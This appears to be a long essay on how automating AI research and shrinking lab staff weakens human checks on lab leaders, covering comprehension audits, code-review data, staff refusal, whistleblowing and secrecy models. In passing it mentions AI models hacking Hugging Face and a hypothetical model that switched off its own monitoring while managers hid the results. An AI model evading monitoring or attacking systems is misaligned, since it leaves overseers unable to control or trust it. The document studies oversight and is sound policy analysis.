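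Some developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that when nobody understood a faulty piece of code, they had an agent diagnose and repair it and then ran the tests. This gets the system working again without anyone learning why it failed. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) adds that colleagues share less knowledge through code review as the volume of AI-written code grows, and that whatever an agent worked out during a session is lost when the session ends.

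*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites remarks by three lab employees. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had no choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read another's output, and that people had still been reading the code a model generation or so earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These remarks fit Bainbridge's account well, though three are too few to show how common such experiences are.

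### The power of the only people who know

In the 1950s the sociologist Michel Crozier studied the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly, which he described in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). Rules settled nearly everything there, including pay, promotion and job assignments. Machine breakdowns were the main unpredictable events, and only the maintenance workers knew how to repair the machines. Production workers suffered when a machine stopped, and supervisors couldn't judge whether a repair needed an hour or a day.

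This gave the maintenance workers much more power than their rank implied. They protected it by keeping drawings and written instructions out of the workshops, adjusting machines by private rules of thumb, and objecting when production workers tried to fix anything. Crozier concluded that people gain power in an organisation by controlling an uncertainty that matters to others.

The last two people who understand a lab's training system would be in a similar position to the maintenance workers. They could tell the chief executive that a safety test would take three months, or that a model had passed it, and nobody else could check. They would not need bad motives to mislead the executive; the maintenance workers mostly wanted to protect their independence. The bargaining power of scarce researchers can also be good for safety, because they could use it to block a dangerous order.

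Having few experts also makes it easier for leaders to hide problems. If only two people understand a system, a chief executive who wants a problem kept quiet has only those two to win over with money or promotion, and may have picked them for their loyalty. If each expert had a 20% chance of going along, independently of the others, the chief executive would win over both experts 4% of the time, but a group of five only 0.03% of the time. Experts who have the same boss and own stock in the same company don't decide independently, so the real chances are probably higher.

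Agents could weaken the experts' monopoly, because a leader can ask an agent to explain the training system. Crozier's maintenance workers would have lost much of their power if the supervisors could have looked up repairs in a reliable manual. But a leader who can't tell whether the agent's explanation is correct becomes dependent on the agent and on whoever configured it.

### Review comments on open-source AI code

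Bodkin and colleagues examined whether people are paying less attention to code by studying pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them. They compared pull requests from early 2024 with those from October 2025 to June 2026, across 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that do AI work. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. About 17% of pull requests in that period showed traces of AI use, which is a minimum because many tools leave no trace.

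| Type of merged change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The comment figures cover only changes that a person reviewed. The last row covers 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. Their review rate fell less, to about 40%, in projects that were active throughout. Weighting projects by number of contributors instead of number of pull requests also eliminates the gap between AI and other changes.

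Review comments per line of code have roughly halved, mostly because changes have become longer. The published totals imply that comments per reviewed change fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1, and the June figure is the same for changes with and without detected AI. Reviewers seem to give each change almost as much attention as before, though each change contains much more code. Comments are a rough measure, because a reviewer may understand a change fully and have nothing to say. The labs may also review their private code differently.

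### Asking people to explain their own work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly. In what they call a comprehension audit, independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who must explain it without help from AI. It has six stages:

1. The auditors learn the lab's systems, much as new technical employees would.
2. They follow code changes, experiments and planned releases, and look for signs that people are paying less attention.
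3. They select contributions to audit, some at random and some because of warning signs. A contribution might be a finished experiment or a change to a training method. It may involve hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed them and accepted the results answers for all of it.
4. They study the work without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. They ask why the team made its choices and how the system can fail, and follow up on weak answers. The team may use AI to find and display its work but not to produce answers. The auditors then grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
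5. After a failure, the lab pauses any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team has put the problem right. Repeated failures suspend the responsible unit's permission to release anything. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force meanwhile.
6. A review board looks for trends across the audits and adjusts the standards.

Teams need to thoroughly understand a system's design, its code and the process that produced it, and to know the results well. They don't have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field already knows.

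In a hypothetical example, a team uses software to choose the best model from many training runs. The team's leader says the software ignores runs that stopped early. When an auditor asks to see the code that does this, the team discovers that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the finished runs. An unfinished run could therefore be chosen, and nobody knows whether that has happened. The team fails the audit, even though the code had passed its tests and colleagues had reviewed every change.

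The formula for the chance that someone notices a fault also gives the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure:

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers hold only if an audit always exposes poor understanding. If audits exposed it only 70% of the time, a lab with a 10% failure rate would need 32 audits instead of 22 for a 90% chance of detecting at least one failure. Like random sampling of agents' work, random audits are better at detecting a general decline than at finding a single badly understood system.

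A trial of 22 audits would occupy two auditors for about three months and take about 150 hours of the lab's time, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. Even for a staff of 50, those 150 hours are less than 1% of working hours. Gaining the understanding would take far more time.

The rule would take the most time to follow after departures. If an expert left and colleagues kept building on the expert's work, those colleagues would have a fixed period to show that they understood it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems. If the example lab dismissed 950 people at once, each remaining person would have less than three weeks to learn each of three unfamiliar systems, even if they did nothing else. The rule would therefore force a lab to shrink gradually or stop developing some of its systems.

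### Objections to comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues answer several objections to the audits. The audits don't require a full understanding of modern AI models, which nobody has. Because staff might cram for the meeting, they get little notice, and auditors look for evidence that the team already had the understanding when it approved the work. To avoid blaming individuals for systems they could not control, the grade applies to the team's work and must not affect anyone's performance review. This last answer is only partly convincing, because a failure can stop a launch, and colleagues will know whose answers caused the failure.

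Auditors might also be lenient with a lab that pays them or controls their access, or might not know enough to ask hard questions. Bodkin and colleagues want qualified auditors who have deep access and preferably are not chosen by the lab. OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised to admit embedded auditors, though neither has agreed to let them test what staff understand. Competition could still lead labs to weaken the audits, so Bodkin and colleagues propose a common standard, ideally required by law. They answer the complaint that researchers would resist more procedure by arguing that labs are already accepting more of it from regulators and outside testers.

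A more basic objection is that people don't need to understand the systems because AI could review AI. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, so people should keep understanding the systems until somebody does. That is a reasonable default for work this dangerous, but their argument doesn't show that people who pass an audit would catch what AI reviewers miss. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that they would, since people found more faults in code they knew better.

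No lab has yet tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a trial with no failures could mean either that staff understood their work or that the audits were too weak to detect what they didn't understand.

Under the proposed standard, a team passes if at least one person can answer for each important aspect of the work. A small lab could therefore pass every audit with a system that only one person understands, until that person leaves. Auditors could prevent this by requiring two people to explain each critical system separately, which would also make it harder for one expert to mislead the lab's leaders.

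## How staff refusal restrains lab leaders

An expert whom nobody can replace could mislead the head of a lab, but could also refuse to help with something dangerous. How much a refusal matters depends on how much output the lab loses before someone else can do the work. The threat of this loss gives staff leverage over leaders. A rough measure of that leverage is the share of output that stops, multiplied by the time the leader needs to replace the people who stopped.

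Suppose a tenth of the example lab's original 1,000 staff stop work, and managers need 26 weeks to replace them. The lab loses a tenth of its research for 26 weeks, which equals 2.6 weeks of its whole output. After the cuts, a tenth of the staff is only five people, and the loss depends on what the agents can do without them:

| Who stops work | Research that stops | Time to replace them | Loss, in weeks of the lab's whole output |
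|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 26 weeks | 2.6 |
| 5 of 50, when agents can take over their work | 10% | 1 working day | 0.02 |
| 5 of 50, when agents need their direction | 10% | 26 weeks | 2.6 |
| 5 of 50, when only they understand a system that all the research needs | 100% | 26 weeks | 26 |

A walkout by five employees delays the lab by less than an hour if AI agents can take over their work. But if the agents need their direction, each of the five has twenty times the leverage that one employee had at the larger lab.

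### Leaving or arguing

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two things people can do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, since leaders listen more carefully to a complaint from someone who might leave. But departures can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go.

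Hirschman also considered why American officials who opposed the Vietnam War so rarely resigned. They told themselves they could do more good from inside, and the worse the policy became, the more necessary their presence seemed. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described a similar position among AI researchers, who can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

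If 2% of staff are worried enough to resign, that is 20 people at the original example lab of 1,000, and some can leave while others stay and argue. At the lab of 50, it is one person, who has to choose between leaving and staying to argue. Resigning would also be harder if every frontier lab needed only 50 people, because someone who left one might not find a job at another, and the leaders would know it.

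### Who goes first

Most people will not refuse alone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. In his example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person, so a very small difference between two crowds can determine whether one person breaks a window or 100 people riot.

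A chain of refusals, in which each person joins once enough colleagues have, could be easier or harder to start at a lab of 50 than at a lab of 1,000, depending on whether people respond to the number of colleagues who have joined or to their share of the staff. Someone who waits for 100 colleagues will never join at the smaller lab. Someone who waits for a tenth of the staff needs only five others there, compared with 100 at the larger lab. People who want safety in numbers probably respond to the number, while people who want to know whether their worry is reasonable may care more about the share.

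Somebody has to refuse first. If 20 of the original 1,000 employees would refuse even if nobody else did, a randomly chosen staff of 50 from that group would include one of them on average, and there is a 35% chance that it would include none.

### Google's drone contract

In 2018 Google staff learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 of them, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking Google to stop, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

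Bloomberg reported that nine Google engineers refused to build an air gap, a security feature the company needed to compete for sensitive military work, and that managers postponed it. Nine people in a company of about 85,000 could delay the feature because they were the ones who would have had to build it.

Staff pressure is the best explanation for Google's retreat from Project Maven, but leaving cost Google fairly little. The contract was reportedly worth about $15 million at first, though Google had hoped it would lead to much larger ones. Other contractors continued the work, so the Pentagon still got its software. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

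### The staff who brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and existed partly to overrule the chief executive if the company strayed from its mission. Within days, 738 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. By 22 November Altman had a deal to return. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

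OpenAI's staff have shown more leverage than those of any other AI lab. About 96% of them were ready to quit, they had somewhere to go, and the board could not have replaced them. *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, lists the episode among the signs that AI staff hold real power and expresses hope that they will use it for safety. In this case, they used it to defeat the board, which was the only body that could dismiss their chief executive.

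Many of the staff thought the board had acted rashly, and it never gave them a full explanation. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Staff leverage helps whichever side the staff take, whatever their reasons. If agents had been doing 95% of the research, and the board had kept control of the models and computers, it could have let the staff leave and taken its time replacing them. Automation would then have protected the board's check on the chief executive, but it could equally protect a chief executive from staff with a well-founded objection.

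### Military contracts in 2026

Google's staff had less success the second time. In 2026, more than 580 signed the letter against the company's classified Pentagon deal, about a seventh as many as had signed the Maven letter, and Google kept the deal. The smaller number of signatures may be one reason. Google's leaders had also abandoned the weapons pledge by then, and if they had refused the work, it would have gone to rivals that wanted it.

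OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon early in the year. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics work, resigned in March over the agreement. OpenAI had already added language against domestic surveillance. Customers, the public and staff had all criticized the company, so the change can't be credited to employees alone.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that after Anthropic clashed with senior officials over military uses of its models, its researchers made it harder for the company to reach a deal. A leader who needs researchers' consent can't easily promise a government something those researchers would reject.

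### A petition that the bosses signed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 names at publication, according to Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171.

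More than twice as many people signed the statement as signed Google's letter that spring, but this is weak evidence of staff leverage. The signatories asked nothing of their employers and did not threaten to stop work. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that both companies welcomed the statement.

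The statement may still have made later protests easier. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. People in Granovetter's crowd can see who has already broken a window, but employees often can't tell how many colleagues share a worry. A public list of names shows them, but it doesn't show how many of the signers would take a risk.

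### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, resigned from Anthropic. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, in posts that had more than 170 million views within ten days. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In an interview for Mills (2026), *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared that a race would lead companies to skip steps in overseeing their models.

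Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Dozens of others in the industry backed Coxon, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). This exit prompted people who stayed to speak up, although Hirschman had worried that exit would leave an organisation quieter.

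Losing one researcher who had been there four months can't have slowed Anthropic's work much. Any effect came through publicity. Amodei soon published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, and the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as agreeing with Coxon much more than disagreeing. Within about a week Anthropic had committed to independent evaluators, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) relays. Altman and Elon Musk accepted Amodei's proposal to embed outside watchdogs in AI companies.

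Coxon's resignation may have brought the commitments forward or made them firmer, but Amodei had signed the petition six weeks earlier, and the Hugging Face attack had already put the industry under pressure. The resignation did not stop the work Coxon objected to, and Anthropic and OpenAI went on training more powerful models (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*).

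### What moved OpenAI's leaders?

OpenAI changed several political positions in 2026. It backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised.

Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. A company spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but attributed the new positions to what OpenAI was seeing in its technology and how fast that technology was advancing. People close to the AI companies told Curi that executives had noticed the public backlash against AI, expected some regulation whatever they did, and preferred to shape it.

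All three accounts may be partly true, and each comes from people with a reason to prefer it. Staff like to think they have influence, and companies don't want to seem run by their employees. The dropped donation is probably the best candidate for staff influence, because researchers had objected to that group in particular. The change on the state bills is harder to attribute to staff, since political pressure and the summer's security incidents would have pushed any AI company the same way. It would help to know whether companies with quieter staff changed their positions as much.

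An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If so, staff can influence leaders without threatening to leave, because leaders avoid decisions that might drive people out. Counting letters and resignations would then understate staff leverage, and outsiders might not notice if it disappeared.

### The disputes of November 2026

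By late November the arguments had moved from politics to the models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

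OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was delaying pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and said no incident had prompted this. Staff worries may have contributed to the delay, but the people Mills interviewed described arguments, not refusals to work, so the episode can't show what a refusal would achieve.

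One option under debate was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. That would address the worry about public release, but the companies could still use those models for their own research. Employees who won this concession might therefore become easier to replace.

### Will automation make staff weaker or stronger?

Some AI researchers expect to lose their leverage soon. One who had recently left a top company told CNN that self-improving AI could substantially reduce staff's bargaining power, because companies could replace many of them with models. Other employees said this was why they were speaking up now. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that people asked for.

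The Brookings essay, by contrast, expects the power of AI staff to grow with the technology. It attributes that power to how few people can improve on the best models. One technologist had estimated that perhaps 100 people could build a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since risen. According to Curi, companies have offered the most sought-after researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. If agents take over the routine work and leave the hardest decisions to a few people, those people could be even harder to replace.

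In older industries, automation sometimes let work continue without staff and sometimes left it dependent on a smaller workforce. In August 1983 more than 600,000 American telephone workers went on strike for about three weeks. Repairs and installations piled up, but most calls still went through because automatic exchanges connected them without an operator. On the docks, containers and cranes had replaced most of the workers who once moved cargo by hand, but the cranes still needed drivers. When employers locked out about 10,500 dockworkers at Pacific ports in 2002, cargo stopped moving along the whole coast for some ten days, until a court ordered the ports to reopen. Unlike AI researchers, the dockworkers also had a strong union with a say in who could take their jobs.

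AI research still depends on its staff, much as docks depend on dockworkers. If every researcher at OpenAI had stopped helping the agents in October 2026, more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks would have stalled, and nobody would have assigned new ones. xAI still needed people after its researchers left, and it got them when SpaceX bought Cursor.

Automation may first increase staff's leverage over lab leaders and then eliminate it. While agents can do only 95% of the research, the work can't proceed without the people who do the remaining 5%, so those people have more leverage than ever. They lose it once agents can do that part too, which could happen shortly after their leverage peaks.

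For this reason, high pay and attentive executives are poor evidence that staff will keep their leverage. A better test is whether a team's agents can continue its research at the same pace and quality while the team is on holiday for two weeks. If they can, a strike by the team could not disrupt the lab much. If the research stalls or drifts into useless experiments, a strike could be very disruptive. Sudden resignations also show how long the lab takes to recover, and whether it replaces the people who left with new staff or with agents. Labs could collect this data now, although leaders who learned that they no longer needed their staff would have little reason to publish it.

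### Would a small staff be willing to refuse?

Leverage restrains a leader only if people are prepared to use it, and a leader who cuts a lab to 50 can influence that.

Owning shares in the company can affect whether staff are willing to refuse. Suppose staff own a tenth of a lab worth $500 billion. Divided equally, that is $50 million each for 1,000 people and $1 billion each for 50. Someone with a billion dollars that depends on the next model has a strong reason not to delay it. But the effect depends on whether people already own their shares and can sell them. Employees who have to stay to receive their shares lose money by leaving, while those who have already sold some can afford to quit. Coxon left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, meaning become the employee's own, but still held shares in OpenAI. Drake Thomas, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote that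 he would be willing to give up all of his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he expected many colleagues to feel the same. Giving up equity is harder than writing about it, and Anthropic's record-breaking stock market debut in November increased the amount of money they would lose.

Selecting staff for obedience may matter more than reducing their number. If 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees would refuse a particular dangerous order, cutting the staff to a random 50 would leave about ten refusers. If managers instead try to keep only those who would obey, and correctly identify three-quarters of the refusers, they choose from the remaining 850 people, 50 of whom would refuse, and end up with about three. The managers don't have to be especially good judges of character because they need so few people, whereas a lab that needs 1,000 scarce researchers can't turn away as many.

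Firing employees can deter those who remain from dissenting. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, and Curi took this as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent. In Granovetter's crowd, removing the person with threshold 1, who joins once one other person has, is enough to prevent the riot. At a lab of 50, the chief executive probably knows which employee is in that position.

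The chief executive may hesitate to dismiss an employee who refuses an order if that employee is the only one who understands the training system. A rule that two people must understand every critical system would make each expert easier to dismiss. The two would have to refuse together to have the leverage that a sole expert has.

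## Reporting wrongdoing when few people know of it

An employee who can't stop a dangerous project by refusing to work on it can still tell someone who might stop it. A whistleblower is a person inside an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger through internal channels, to an authority or to the public. Reporting takes less leverage than refusing, since even an employee whose walkout would delay the lab by an hour can prompt an investigation, but only if they know about the problem.

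### Six stages of a disclosure

Suppose the example lab's managers are hiding test results in which a new model switched off its own monitoring. For the results to reach someone who can act, an employee has to learn of them, judge them serious, have proof, choose where to report them, convince whoever receives the report, and survive retaliation. A smaller staff affects each of these steps.

If one employee in ten knows of the results, five people know after the cuts instead of 100. Agents run the tests, so no junior engineer comes across the results by chance. Unless the agents report what they see, only those five people could disclose the results.

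Those five are probably senior and understand the results well. But people who are unsure whether something is serious usually want to ask a colleague, and the only colleague who could give an opinion may be the one who hid the results.

Proof of wrongdoing may be easier to find at a small lab, where a manager who wants to bury a result might tell an agent to do it rather than a colleague. An instruction to an agent is written down, while a conversation with a colleague may leave no trace. But the lab also logs who opens which file, so if only one employee looked at the results last week, the proof would reveal who supplied it.

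At a large company, an employee can bypass their manager and report wrongdoing to the legal department or a compliance officer. At a lab of 50 where only five people know of the wrongdoing, the compliance officer may be one of the five or a friend of the manager. An outside investigator looking for a second witness will have at most four other people to ask. A whistleblower who loses their job will also find few openings at other small labs, as would someone who resigns.

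To take invented numbers, suppose each person who knows has a 50% chance of judging the results serious, a 50% chance of having proof, a 20% chance of being willing to report, and a 50% chance of convincing the recipient. Multiplying these gives each person a 2.5% chance of reporting successfully. By the formula for noticing faults, the chance that at least one person succeeds is 92% if 100 people know and 12% if five do.

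If fear of exposure makes each of the five people half as willing to report, the chance that at least one of them does falls to 6%. If all five also have proof, the chance returns to 12%. Better evidence can therefore make up for greater fear, but not for the loss of 95 possible whistleblowers. The calculation assumes that people decide independently and leaves out retaliation, which comes too late to stop the first disclosure but can deter the next one.

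### Anonymity in a group of five

If k people knew a secret that leaked and the leader has no other clue, each of them has a 1/k chance of being the source. That is 1% in a group of 100 and 20% in a group of five. If the leader is one of the five, the chance is 25% for each of the other four.

Leaders usually have other clues about who made a report. Suppose one person objected to the project in a meeting, and the leader thinks an objector is four times as likely to report as anyone else. The leader would then put the chance that the objector made the report at 4/(4 + 99), or about 4%, if there are 100 suspects, and at 4/(4 + 4), or 50%, if there are five.

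The leader may not need to know who reported the wrongdoing. The leader could remove all five people from the project with little disruption if agents can take over their work, but removing 100 people would probably end it.

Wright notes that the two dozen or more people who told Axios about the safety disputes of November 2026 spoke anonymously. OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands of people, so it would be hard to guess who the sources were. At a lab of 50 people, two dozen sources would be about half the staff.

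In a small group, unlike a large one, all four subordinates can report together, so that they corroborate one another and the leader has nobody to single out. But each has to trust the other three enough to raise the idea, since any one of them could warn the leader.

### Who reports, and what happens to them

People overestimate how likely they would be to report wrongdoing. In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange asked 149 students to write a statement recruiting others for a sensory deprivation study. The experimenter had described the study's frightening effects and told them not to mention these. The students could report the study to an ethics committee by putting a form in a box. About 77% wrote the statement, 14% refused, and 9% reported the study. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, 65% predicted they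 would report it.

An AI researcher has longer to think than those students did, but also much more to lose. The result is a good reason not to rely on a staff survey in which most people say they would speak up.

Even so, employees expose a good deal of fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2024* collected 1,921 cases from investigators. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and 52% of the tips came from employees, so employees exposed roughly a fifth of the frauds. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Both studies can count only frauds that somebody discovered.

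Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample, compared with 14% in other industries. No such reward exists for reporting a dangerous AI model, and researchers who own shares in their lab have a financial reason to stay silent.

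Eighty-two percent of the employees whom Dyck and colleagues could name said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. These cases were major scandals, and milder ones may end better. In a 2010 survey of American federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of those who thought their employer had identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's surveys of American workers, the share of people who reported misconduct and said they faced retaliation for it rose from 21% in 2013 to 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. The rise is steep enough to make any single figure doubtful.

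The federal survey is the most useful of these studies for a small lab because it covers people who believed their employer knew who they were. None of the studies compares secrets known to five people with secrets known to 100, so estimating the effect of group size requires a model.

### How long a secret lasts

The physicist David Robert Grimes built one to test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. In the model of Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, N people know a secret, and p is the chance that a given person reveals it within a year, deliberately or by accident. One leak is enough to expose it. The chance that it has come out after t years is

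L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study (in which health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated), and flawed forensic work at the FBI. The estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million.

Take the highest estimate and a secret that 100 people keep for five years. The part in square brackets comes to 0.0242, and five times that is 0.121, so the chance of exposure is 1 − e^(−0.121), or 11%. The same calculation gives the other figures:

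| People who know | Chance of exposure in five years, lowest p | Chance of exposure in five years, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |

The two columns differ so much that the model can't predict how long a particular secret will last. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, gives several reasons to distrust the estimates of p. Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the estimates are probably too high. The three cases also have little in common, and in one of them, the Tuskegee study, the researchers had published their work in medical journals.

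Another problem biases p in the opposite direction. Grimes deliberately counted whole agencies, including all 30,000 NSA employees, as people who knew, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, p for that case would be about 100 times higher. The errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

A reader, nmrqip (2016), also pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the equation failed when the number of people changed over time. Some of the curves showed the probability that a secret had come out falling as the years passed. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over time, and the results for groups of constant size still stand. Even for those groups, the formula caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, so it gives a million people a 37% chance of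 keeping a secret for a year.

For small groups, the risk of exposure is still roughly proportional to the number of people who know. Cutting that number from 100 to five lowers the risk by about 95%, whatever each person's actual chance of talking, provided that the five are as likely to talk as the others were.

Hagen also relays a point by the philosopher M Dentith that matters more for AI labs. The three people who exposed these secrets were employees who found out about the wrongdoing but had not taken part in it. The example lab loses most of the people who might find out in this way, even if the number of wrongdoers stays the same. Wrongdoers also may not need to keep a secret for long. Hagen notes that many conspiracies succeed before anyone exposes them. A lab could train and use a model within months.

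Staff cuts reduce the number of people who can reveal a secret only if the secret begins after the cuts. If 100 employees knew of a project and 95 have since lost their jobs, all 100 can still reveal it, and 95 of them no longer have a job at the lab to protect. A shrinking lab with something to hide therefore has a strong reason to pay departing employees to stay silent.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

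In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of equity at risk. After the press coverage, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not. It removed the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from their promises.

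In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could also have deterred staff from going to regulators.

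A contract like this is more likely to silence a small group. Suppose 2% of departing employees would give up their shares rather than sign. If 100 people leave, there is an 87% chance that at least one refuses and can tell the public about the agreement. If five leave, the chance is 10%. The lab could also offer each of the five twenty times as much for the same total.

The dispute created public pressure that led OpenAI to give up its clause. Jacob Coxon could then criticise the company publicly in 2026 while still holding its shares, which the old terms might have put at risk. The dispute also prompted lawmakers in California and Washington to begin writing protections for AI staff. But a company under no public scrutiny might keep such a clause.

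### California's SB 53 and newer state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly sets safety and transparency duties for companies that train the largest models. Any employee who reasonably believes that a company has broken the law, including SB 53, can report it to the authorities, and the company may not retaliate.

Fewer people are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 protects them only if they are "covered employees", which the definitions on FindLaw limit to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports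 that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that courts could read "covered employee" broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or so narrowly that it includes only part of a safety team. At the example lab, the narrow reading might cover only three people, and would exclude an engineer who happened to find the hidden test results.

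The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out cyberattacks that a model carries out on a person's orders, since it covers only those carried out without meaningful human oversight. An employee could still report such an attack if it was illegal, but might have trouble reporting a leader's dangerous plans before anyone had broken the law.

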